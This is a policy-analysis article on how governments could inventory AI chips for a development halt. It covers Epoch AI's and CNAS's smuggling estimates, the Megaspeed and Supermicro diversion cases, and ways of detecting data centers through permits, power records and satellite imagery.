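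A listed company's report gives no locations, and a state that wanted to hide chips could have an unlisted company make them. Foreign suppliers' records are harder for Beijing to control. Until the United States tightened its export rules, Huawei relied on TSMC for processor dies and on imported high-bandwidth memory. The sellers' records could show how many of these parts reached Huawei or its intermediaries, which would put an upper limit on the number of chips made with them. They would not cover chips made with Chinese dies and Chinese memory, which export controls encourage Huawei to make more of.

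## Chips that were smuggled, resold or never recorded

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, somewhat more than xAI owned at the time. Epoch is 90% confident that the number was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Sales and export records place most of these chips in other countries, so officials who began a count from those records would look for most of them in the wrong country.

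The estimate covers only hardware that entered China. It leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. American rules generally allow these rentals, and inspectors could find the chips in those data centers.

### How Epoch AI reaches its figure

Epoch estimates the number of smuggled chips from two kinds of evidence. Indictments and press investigations describe chips being diverted from legitimate supply chains. Reporters have also documented resale inside China by interviewing dealers, reading contracts and viewing photographs of restricted chips. A smuggled chip has to be diverted and then sold to its final user, so the two kinds of evidence should lead to roughly the same total.

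Epoch lists a dozen alleged cases of chip diversion from 2024 and 2025, involving about 157,000 chips, equivalent in computing power to 282,000 H100s. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of that computing power. Courts have not ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch therefore assumes that the reports are about 80% accurate overall, and it counts between half and all of the alleged Supermicro chips and between none and all of the alleged Megaspeed chips.

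It then has to allow for smuggling that nobody has discovered:

smuggled = alleged × accuracy of the reports ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

The last term is mostly a guess. Epoch uses a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80% (the top is 60% in one of its notes), partly because investigators catch about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud.

The total depends heavily on this guess. In a rough calculation, the midpoints for the two big cases plus the smaller cases come to about 190,000 H100-equivalents, or a little over 150,000 after the 80% adjustment. If a quarter of smuggling comes to light, the total is about 610,000. At 10% it is 1.5 million, and at 80% it is 190,000. Epoch's full simulation, which varies every uncertain input, gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that range comes from not knowing how much smuggling goes unnoticed.

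Epoch estimates the resale side by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. It assumes between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, most selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors and spoken to 25 of them, and one dealer told The New York Times about a single order for 2,000 chips. Epoch raises its upper limit on sales per dealer for April to July 2025, when the United States restricted the H20 and, according to the Financial Times, smugglers sold over $1 billion of AI chips. It also adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling without a dealer. The median estimate is 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

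Epoch gets its estimate of 660,000 by averaging random draws from the two sides, giving diversion more weight. Averaging also makes the combined range narrower than either original range, as Epoch acknowledges. This narrowing would be fully justified only if the errors on the two sides were unrelated, but five of the cases appear on both lists, and much of the rest comes from the same few newspapers. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

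### The earlier estimate for 2024

In June 2025, CNAS estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In October 2023, the same researchers had estimated a 50% chance that the 2024 number would exceed 12,500 if smugglers made a concerted effort.

A search of three Chinese online marketplaces found 132 listings for restricted chips, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers mentioned their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to every listing gives 98,400 chips, which is close to the total of roughly 100,000 H100s that CNAS derives for December 2024.

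CNAS calls these data "patchy and likely unreliable". Only one of the three sites showed stock figures, and only for some listings. Some listings were probably fake or offered counterfeit goods, and two dealers may have advertised the same chips. The largest sales probably don't appear online, because big buyers get better prices by going directly to suppliers. The listings are good evidence that China has an open market in restricted chips, but they don't reliably show how large it is.

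The CNAS figure is much lower than Epoch's mainly because it covers one year instead of two and counts chips instead of computing power. For a fairer comparison, Epoch combines the CNAS estimate for 2024 with ChinaTalk's for 2025.

| | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| Chips, both years | 378,000 | 466,000 |
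| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

These are medians, so the yearly figures don't add up exactly. Over both years, Epoch's estimate is 23% higher for chips but 47% higher for computing power, because Epoch assumes smugglers moved newer models. It thinks about 83% of the chips in 2024 were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed 67%, with more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch assumes about half were Blackwells, each with the computing power of around 2.5 H100s.

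The three estimates are close given how little anyone knows, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch took the structure of its resale model and several of its ranges from CNAS.

CNAS also explains why better data are scarce. An American exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules willfully, so it has little reason to find out where its chips end up. The Bureau of Industry and Security had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and Chinese law and an agreement with Beijing reportedly limit what it can investigate inside China. Independent researchers were able to trace American chips to the Russian military only because Ukrainian soldiers recovered the weapons that contained them, and nobody in China has a similar reason to collect evidence.

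### Megaspeed and the missing 50,000 chips

Smuggling totals estimate how many chips are missing, but an inventory would have to find them. Two large cases give some idea of how hard that is, even when investigators know which company to ask about.

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power, much of it from data centers in Malaysia. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, for at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia had catalogued servers equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is 50,000 chips, more than a third of the imports. Epoch AI converts this difference to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times the size of the largest hidden project that a halt would need to rule out.

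The missing chips may not have gone to China. Some could have been in boxes, in a data center that Nvidia did not visit, or on their way to Malaysia when Nvidia made its list. Megaspeed has subsidiaries in several countries, including Indonesia. Epoch's simulation therefore allows for the possibility that none of the 50,000 reached China.

The American government suspected a problem well before the press reported the numbers. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* summarizes a November 2026 joint statement by the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department. Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024, after its monitoring systems picked up signs of possible diversion. In May 2025, at least four months later, it asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June its agents visited Megaspeed with Singapore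 officials.

The sellers had the records all along, so at least part of the delay came from not asking for them. But the records did not settle the matter. Seventeen months after the visit, the joint statement confirmed that a criminal investigation was now under the Justice Department, but announced no charges. By then no government had publicly said where the 50,000 chips were, whereas the draft treaty sets a deadline of 120 days for a whole country.

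Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months, according to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given it permission. Anyone counting chips by the buyer's name would need to know about such subsidiaries.

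Investigators also had trouble establishing who ran Megaspeed. American agents interviewed a woman as its chief executive in June 2025, although she had left its board in November 2023, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*. Singapore later barred her from the country for giving investigators inaccurate information about her role.

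Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips, and has required one to send high-performance American chips out of the country only since July 2025. For chips that left before then, officials may have only customs declarations, which depend on the exporter describing the goods honestly. CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* reports that in November 2026 the trade ministry was still checking with customs whether any of Speedmatrix's chips had left the country.

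Malaysian officials gave different accounts of the matter within a few days. The trade minister said that his ministry had not opened an investigation of Speedmatrix and had seen no evidence that the company had broken Malaysian law. The prime minister said there was no evidence that the hardware had left Malaysia. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* reports that the home minister said police had been investigating the use of Malaysia as a transit point for 19 months, but declined to say what they had found.

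Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. The Malaysian ministry has since said that it "has never cleared" the company and that its visits were part of regular monitoring of data centers. An inspector checking whether a data center is operating normally may well not count its chips.

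In November 2026, Megaspeed hired an American law firm to carry out what it called a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*. The company has not published how many chips it owns or which models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If the law firm publishes a total with serial numbers, governments could compare it with Nvidia's sales. They would also learn how long an owner trying to clear its name needs to count 100,000 chips.

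### Supermicro and the servers that inspectors saw

A count at Megaspeed's sites found fewer chips than the records showed. In the Supermicro case, inspectors apparently saw the right number of servers, but the servers were fake.

American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with diverting about $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro's servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro; a colleague in its Taiwan office; and a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun (Scannell, 2026, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*). The indictment alleges that they placed orders through a company in Southeast Asia and supplied false documents about who would use the servers. When the manufacturer's auditors came, they saw non-working copies, some with serial-number labels, while the real servers were on their way to China.

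According to the indictment, a Commerce Department officer also saw copies during a December 2025 inspection, in place of servers that were supposedly in storage but had already gone to China. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023, more than two years earlier.

Published accounts do not make clear who first became suspicious. Epoch AI notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the Southeast Asian company long before the allegations became public. Charges came about 29 months after the scheme allegedly began.

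The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that the Southeast Asian company accounted for 5% of Supermicro's revenue from 2024 to 2025. Prosecutors say the company could not have stored or used as many servers as it bought. Anyone who compared its purchases with the size and power supply of its buildings could have noticed the mismatch without inspecting any servers. During a count, officials with access to the sales records could make that comparison for every large buyer in a few weeks.

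Epoch puts the alleged diversion at about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. It points out that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, about a fifth of the total, all in April and May 2025. Prosecutors also claim that most of the servers went to China through a network of brokers, but they can win a conviction without showing which building each server is in now.

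Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The third defendant was still at large when prosecutors announced the case. In August 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge export documents. They included a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

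Supermicro is not a defendant. It said the alleged conduct broke its rules, and it cut ties with all three men. According to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation*, the company later dismissed several more employees after an internal investigation and maintained that senior management had known nothing.

The case matters for any inventory that relies on site visits, because an inspector who only reads labels in a warehouse can record chips as present when they aren't there. Switching on a sample of servers would catch this, but it would take longer and require people who know the hardware. A company's own auditors may also have reasons to ignore problems. The indictment alleges that during one audit, an auditor was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment paid for by the customer.

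### Smaller cases, and chips under the wrong name

Court records can show exactly what someone bought. Singapore prosecutors, for example, allege that two companies bought 917 servers containing restricted Nvidia hardware in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. They brought these charges in November 2026, 21 months after the last purchase. If each server held eight chips, the sale of about 7,300 chips is documented, but the charges do not show where those chips are.

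The US House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with China, reviewed cases from 2025 and 2026 and concluded that enforcement often begins only after the hardware has moved. Investigators then have to trace it back through shell companies and shipping records. Anyone counting chips after a decision to halt would have to do this for every diverted chip at once.

Governments sometimes find smuggled chips after they reach their destination. The committee cites a senior American official who told Reuters in February 2026 that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was using restricted Blackwell chips, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia. An earlier press report had put the number at several thousand. If there were 5,000, they would amount to about 12,500 H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than a project would need to repeat Grok 4's training run in a year. Intelligence services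 may therefore know where some of the most important smuggled chips are, even when no sales record shows their location.

Some chips are recorded under the wrong owner from the start. TSMC made nearly 3 million processor dies for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, which passed them to Huawei. Researchers discovered this in October 2024, when they found a TSMC die inside a Huawei chip. CNAS estimates that 2 to 3 million dies would be enough for 750,000 to 1.1 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, assuming a quarter fail during packaging.

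At Epoch's average conversion for Huawei's 2025 chips, the dies amount to at least half a million H100-equivalents, close to the central estimate for all smuggling. The two figures should not be added together, because the dies became Huawei chips and belong in estimates of Huawei's output. TSMC's count of the dies was presumably accurate throughout, but it would have badly misled anyone using it to work out Huawei's share.

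### Paying people to report

Schemes of this size need brokers, warehouse workers, shippers and accountants, any of whom could tell the authorities. The US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026 and sent it to the House of Representatives. Under the bill, a person who gave original information about an export violation could receive between 10% and 30% of the fines collected, as Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* explains.

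CNAS thinks several of the smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million, which would mean a whistleblower reward of $20 million to $60 million. The bill copies a program for reporting securities fraud that has helped collect at least $7 billion since 2011. It also bars employers from punishing staff who report lawfully.

The bill would be slow to help with a late count unless Congress passed it early. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have 120 days to set up a site for reports, and up to 60 days to open an investigation after a credible one. Together these periods are longer than the draft treaty allows for the whole inventory. The rewards also apply only to export violations, so they would not cover an American owner who failed to declare chips bought at home. A government could offer similar rewards for reporting false declarations. Rewards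 would probably work best for mid-sized clusters, which are too small for satellites to find but need enough staff that somebody might talk.

### Gaps that nobody created on purpose

Chips can also go missing from the records without their owners breaking any law. The smuggling estimates do not cover these chips, which could easily be as numerous as the smuggled ones.

Second-hand sales are the most obvious case. The world had about 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. If the installed base is around 50 million when a count begins in early 2027, those older chips will be about 13% of it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that their owners had privately resold a tenth of them by then. About 670,000 H100-equivalents would have changed hands, about as many as Epoch thinks smugglers took to China. Older chips will make up a larger share if sales of new chips slow down, so the second-hand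 market would matter more under a long halt.

Most resold chips would be easier to recover than smuggled ones. The first owner usually has an invoice naming the buyer, and the buyer has no crime to hide, so a legal duty to report would probably help recover a good part of them.

A bankruptcy can make the records better or worse. An administrator who takes over a failed cloud company has to list its assets. But if the administrator then sells the servers in small lots to whoever bids, a well-documented cluster can be split into 50 smaller ones with poor records. Officials could ask the administrator for the buyers' names if they did so before the case closed and the files went into storage.

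Leased chips are more likely to be counted twice than missed, because the leasing company owns them and the cloud company runs them. If both companies report the same 10,000 chips, the total is 10,000 too high, and that surplus could hide a real shortfall elsewhere. Whoever has physical control of a chip should have to declare it on the reporting form, and the legal owner should only have to name the company that has it.

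Spare and stored chips may be the largest lawful gap between the computing power sold and the computing power in use. A large share of chips are still waiting to be installed, and operators also keep spare servers to replace broken ones. If Google kept 1% of its 5 million H100-equivalents as spares, it would have 50,000 outside its working clusters, more than a worrying hidden project would need. Google has good reason to track such expensive equipment, so it could probably list its spares if officials asked.

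Plans can change while chips are in storage. Bloomberg reported that a data-center operator had set aside 68.4 megawatts in Malaysia for Megaspeed and later given the space to another cloud company. Any chips Megaspeed had bought for that site would have had to go elsewhere. A licence or order naming the original site would then give the wrong location, even if it was truthful when written.

Small owners, such as universities and start-ups with a few servers, would probably make the most mistakes per chip. Few of them have staff who handle export rules or asset registers. Their mistakes matter less for a halt because each owner has so few chips.

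### What Beijing may already know

Epoch AI points out that selling restricted American chips is not illegal inside China. A Chinese company that owns them may therefore have little reason to hide them from its own government, even if the people who brought them in carefully hid them from the US government.

At least one company seems to have told its regulators about its restricted chips. Tech & Business' *China AI Firm Discloses $92 Million in Banned Nvidia Chip Servers* reports that a Chinese AI company disclosed its restricted Nvidia servers in order to comply with official requirements. The article is weak evidence on its own, because it is a brief machine-assisted summary of a Bloomberg story and gives neither the company's name nor the number of chips. At the prices in Epoch's cases, about $25,000 to $50,000 per H100, $92 million would buy roughly 1,800 to 3,700 H100s.

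The claim is plausible, though. A company that wants to list its shares or borrow against its equipment has to explain what it owns, and a smuggled server can be its most valuable asset. China's government could also order every data center in the country to report its chips, however the chips got there. American officials trying to trace the same chips would have to start in Singapore or Malaysia and reconstruct a route that someone had deliberately hidden.

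The best list of smuggled chips may be one that only the Chinese government can compile. Under a halt by agreement, China could include those chips in its declaration, and the total would be higher than Nvidia's records of legal sales would predict. Chinese officials might hesitate, because the serial numbers would lead American prosecutors to the people who supplied the chips. The US government could make disclosure easier by promising not to use the declaration in smuggling cases, but it would give up evidence against networks it has spent years investigating.

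### How large the missing share is

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch's comparisons imply that China had roughly 1.2 million from legal imports and its own factories, excluding smuggled chips.

| Epoch AI's estimate | Smuggled H100-equivalents | Share of the world's stock | Share of China's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the 90% range | 290,000 | 1.5% | 19% |
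| Median | 660,000 | 3% | 35% |
| Top of the 90% range | 1.6 million | 8% | 57% |

A count that found every chip except the smuggled ones could still cover about 97% of the world's computing power. It would miss about a third of China's, and possibly more than half. Even the lowest estimate of smuggled computing power is seven times the size of the largest hidden project that a halt would need to rule out.

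Dealers describe orders ranging from dozens of chips to a few thousand, so the chips smuggled into China are probably spread among many buyers. But the Chinese state could order the owners to hand them over, and sellers' records outside China would not show the transfer.

The share for 2026 is harder to predict. Smuggling grew between 2024 and 2025, partly because the United States restricted the H20. Since then, the United States has allowed some H200 sales to China and prosecutors have broken up several of the largest known networks, which should both reduce smuggling. If smuggling had stopped at the end of 2025, the smuggled chips already in China would still be a little over 1% of an installed base of 50 million.

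## Finding data centers through permits, power use and satellite images

A smuggled chip may have no useful sales record, but anyone who runs it needs electricity and has to get rid of the heat. Governments that have lost track of chips can therefore look for buildings where the chips could be running. This works well for the largest data centers and badly for small ones. It can't find chips in storage, which use no power.

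### How much power a cluster draws

An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, which is slightly more than the average American home.

| H100s | Power | An ordinary user of roughly as much |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | A steelworks with a large electric furnace |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | A big car factory |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | A large office tower |
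| 16 | 22 kilowatts | A small restaurant |

A country has few users of 140 megawatts, and officials could check every one, but many factories draw 14 megawatts and even more buildings draw 1.4. Clusters run all night during training, which helps a little to distinguish them from offices, but cold stores and chemical plants also run all night.

The 16,000 to 40,000 H100s needed to repeat Grok 4's training run within a year would draw 22 to 56 megawatts. If a hidden project kept them all in one building, its power use would stand out to almost any utility, but if it split them among ten buildings, each would draw only 2 to 6 megawatts.

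### Newer chips need less power

The table above applies to H100s, and newer chips do the same work with less electricity. Epoch AI's pages on individual sites give enough data to calculate how much less. The figures below come from *Colossus 2*, *Google Omaha*, *Huawei Horinger* and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, and, for Colossus 1, from the *Satellite explorer*. "IT power" is the power for the computing equipment alone. Cooling and other overhead add 20–50%.

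| Site | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents that 12 megawatts could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | 340 | 276,000 | 1.2 | 10,000 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.85 | 14,000 |
| Google Omaha, 2026 | 237 | 199,000 | 1.2 | 10,000 |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 395 | 904,000 | 0.44 | 27,000 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 | 81,000 | 2.1 | 6,000 |
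| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, China | 221 | 123,000 | 1.8 | 7,000 |

Suppose a search could find any site with more than 12 megawatts of IT power. It would miss clusters of up to 10,000 H100-equivalents if they were built like Colossus 1, or up to 27,000 if they used the mix of chips that Epoch expects in Omaha in 2028. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued for three years, a new cluster would need about a quarter of the power for the same computing capacity.

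Huawei's chips need more than twice as much power as the Nvidia Blackwells in Colossus 2 to do the same amount of computing. A covert Chinese project with 40,000 H100-equivalents would need about 84 megawatts of IT power if it used the Huawei chips at Horinger, but only 34 if it used smuggled Blackwells. The smuggled chips, which have the worst sales records, would therefore also be harder to find by their power use. If the halt stopped chip production, the problem would at least not grow, because hidden chips don't become more efficient.

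### Who can get the evidence

Some of the evidence is open to anyone with an internet connection, and some of it only to a court or a spy.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Who can get it | Does it work if the state won't help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and environmental permits | Address, owner, number of buildings planned | Often the public in the United States; it varies elsewhere | Only if the state publishes them |
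| Backup-generator licences | Number and size of generators | The same | The same |
| Grid-connection requests | Power requested, and when | Utilities and regulators; sometimes the public | Rarely |
| Utility bills | Power actually used | The utility; others usually need a legal order | Only through espionage |
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling units, generators, substations | Anyone who pays | Yes |
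| Heat images | Signs that equipment is running | Intelligence services and some commercial buyers | Yes |
| Employees, contractors and neighbors | Hidden rooms, owners, chip models | Whoever they are willing to talk to | Yes, at some risk to them |
| Intercepted communications | Plans and orders | Intelligence services | Yes |

Data centers in the United States normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel backup generators pollute, and Epoch AI has found blueprints, addresses and owners' names in the applications. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak demand. But some of the largest AI data centers now install much less backup power than their peak demand, so estimates based on permits can be too low.

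Permits also record what a company asked to do, which may not be what it did. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The same study reports that the owner of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, said in April 2025 that its steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations.

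Utility bills would be better evidence of what a site is doing. A government could order its utilities to list every customer that draws more than, say, 5 megawatts, and the list would probably be ready within days. Some governments already collect part of this information. The European Union requires annual energy reports from data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough to run about 400 H100s, though it exempts sites used only for defense.

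Abroad, an intelligence service would have to steal the electricity bills or secretly measure the grid. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests converting a site's energy use into a rough number of operations, but warns that this may detect only large violations.

They consider infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed sites, because computing equipment gives off heat that is difficult to mask. Commercial infrared images have also become sharper. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched a satellite that can resolve details of about 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists expects images at that resolution to show useful signs of data centers, but leaves testing this to future research. However, factories also give off heat, and Wasil and colleagues note that a state could hide a data center's heat by pumping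 it into a large body of water.

Intercepted communications are of limited use. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the data that chips exchange during training travels over the data center's internal network, where outsiders can't see it. A project split among several sites would have to send some of that data between buildings, which might give intelligence services another way to detect the project.

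People can reveal facts that sensors can't detect, such as which company owns the servers in a rented hall. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, so suppliers' documents could also lead to hidden sites. For example, an investigator could ask a maker of industrial chillers why a warehouse company had ordered 40 of them.

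### How Epoch AI finds and measures data centers

Epoch AI's map is the best public test of how well outsiders can find data centers. Epoch's researchers usually first learn of a site from a company announcement, a news report, a commercial database or social media. They then look for newly cleared land in free, low-resolution satellite images, and buy sharper images of the likely buildings. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

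They look for three things that a warehouse or factory is unlikely to have together: rows of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The cooling units also give a measure of the site's size, since almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from equipment such as lights and power supplies. Epoch estimates each cooling unit's capacity from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. It estimates the number of chips by dividing the power by the amount each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the server and network.

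At Google's site in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, its model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure.

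These results are impressive, but they are not a blind test, because Epoch had adjusted the model to fit the same reference data. Its further analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the type of cooler can cause much larger errors. Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, so its first calculation came to 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

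In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the map covered 44% of the world's AI computing power, across 86 sites. By November 6 the estimate was 45%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. Later that month Epoch AI listed 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts.

A government with more staff and the power to demand records would find more sites than Epoch, which concentrates on the largest ones and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. But owners or reporters had already publicized many of the sites on the map, and a covert project would try to avoid publicity, so the 45% is not a detection rate.

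### Colossus 2, the easy case

Colossus 2 in Memphis was the world's largest known AI data center in September 2026, with about 946 megawatts of IT power and 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Its owner, SpaceXAI, did not try to hide it. Epoch could follow the construction from the first land clearing in February 2025, and by September it could count 121 chillers.

SpaceX later published figures in an S-1, the filing an American company makes before selling shares to the public. Those figures imply that the site's chips and servers would use about 830 megawatts by mid-2026. Epoch adds other computing equipment to get 946 megawatts of IT power. Epoch also calculated about 850 megawatts from the cooling units visible in June 2026 and about 900 from the gas turbines.

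Epoch treats the agreement as confirmation that the expansion happened on time. It is also a fair check on the method, since estimates from equipment outside the building came within about 10% of the figure based on the company's disclosures. But at a site this big, the gap between 850 and 946 megawatts would be enough to power about 110,000 H100-equivalents.

Even here, an official who read only Tennessee's permits would have missed gas turbines for the site. The company put them just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster.

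### Could a search find 10,000 chips?

Epoch AI's map offers little direct support for the view of Scher and colleagues and *How to Catch a GPU* that a search could find sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, at least if nobody is hiding them. The sites on the map average about 160 megawatts, more than ten times what 10,000 H100s draw. Epoch AI also warns that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find and can add up to a significant amount.

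The claim is most convincing for a government searching its own territory, because it would have few places to check. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a 2023 estimate by the researchers Pilz and Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts. If teams of two each inspected one site every two days, about 50 inspectors could visit all 1,325 in 100 days. The estimate probably misses some corporate and Chinese sites, and companies have built many more since, but about 120 inspectors could visit even 3,000 sites in the same time.

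The list becomes much longer below that size. Pilz and Heim estimate that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 70 H100s. Their estimate covers only buildings that somebody has labeled as data centers. Visiting 30,000 sites in 100 days would take 1,200 inspectors.

In a country that refuses inspections, the evidence for the 10,000-chip claim is much weaker. Epoch has measured large Chinese sites without the Chinese government's help. Colored smears left by moving fans in a satellite image led it to judge that Huawei's first building at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, was operating in June 2025. Later images appeared to show water vapor above the cooling towers. But construction at Horinger began after an official ceremony, the local government publishes notices about its progress, and the site draws 12 times as much power as 10,000 H100s would.

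The Federation of American Scientists is more doubtful that satellite images can find a data center without prior leads, though it considers them good for tracking construction at a known site. Even data centers of 50 to 100 megawatts or more may look too generic to identify, and smaller ones can occupy ordinary commercial buildings.

The Federation's study relies on public images, and intelligence services have better ones, along with spies and intercepted messages. They could also afford to look at far more land. At about $15 per square kilometer, the low end of the Federation's price range, images of all of China would cost around $144 million. Deciding which of the country's industrial buildings to investigate would be harder, and the Federation says that automated detection of data centers is still mostly an idea.

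A late count would also come after most of the construction, when there is less to see. Analysts could partly make up for this by checking archived satellite images from 2023 onward. That would help them find new buildings, but not an old data center whose owner had replaced ordinary servers with AI chips.

### Hiding a site on purpose

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that a state would struggle to hide a data center, even inside a mountain, because it would still have to power it. Transmission lines are almost always above ground, and burying them is expensive and hard to conceal. Diesel generators would need constant deliveries, which the website estimates at one tank truck a day for 10,000 chips.

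The estimate looks low. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip and about 4 kilowatt-hours per liter of diesel, 10,000 chips would burn around 84,000 liters a day, or two to three truckloads. That few trucks would still attract little attention at a mine or a large military base, but 200,000 chips would need about 50 a day, which would be much harder to explain. The website claims only that states could find every relevant data center as long as training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips.

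*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a state could hide clusters of 5,000 chips. It estimates that each cluster would draw about 6 megawatts with H100s, which is too little for power use to be a good way of finding them. The state would probably also have little trouble disguising the extra cooling. As a source of more electricity, the paper cites the US Navy's reactors, which number at least 100 and can each generate tens of megawatts or more. A country with similar reactors could run a hidden cluster without a new power line or fuel trucks.

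*Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise expects outside methods to work poorly on sites that are underwater or otherwise well hidden, if their operators maintain good secrecy. Wasil and colleagues add that a state could put a data center inside a power plant, where large cables and waste heat are normal.

The 10,000-chip limit is therefore reasonable for commercial sites, especially where officials can demand utility records. It should not reassure a government worried about a rival's covert project, because no public test appears to have measured how often analysts find a deliberately hidden site of that size, and a state could respond to better detection by building smaller sites.

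### Shared buildings and private power

Ordinary business arrangements can obscure a cluster even when nobody means to hide it. A company that rents one hall in a shared data center may have no permit, grid connection or electricity account in its own name. A cluster of 1,000 H100s in a 30-megawatt building uses less than 5% of the building's power, and the utility sees only one large customer, the data center operator.

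The building's exterior may not reveal the chips either. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans, but Epoch notes that one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space, but a hidden project could spread its servers out despite the inconvenience.

On-site generation also weakens power records as evidence, because electricity generated on site doesn't appear on a utility bill. But the turbines are often visible from above, and a large gas plant usually needs a pipeline and a permit. *How to Catch a GPU* recommends using power records and images together, since a building that looks ordinary may have an unusual electricity bill, and one that looks unusual may have an ordinary bill.

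### Why finding a building does not count its chips

Once analysts have found a data center, they still have to work out what chips are in it. Horinger has about 170 megawatts of IT power, which Epoch converts to 81,000 H100-equivalents, assuming the chips are Huawei's. If they were Blackwells, the same power could run about 200,000. The finished building would look the same in a satellite image either way.

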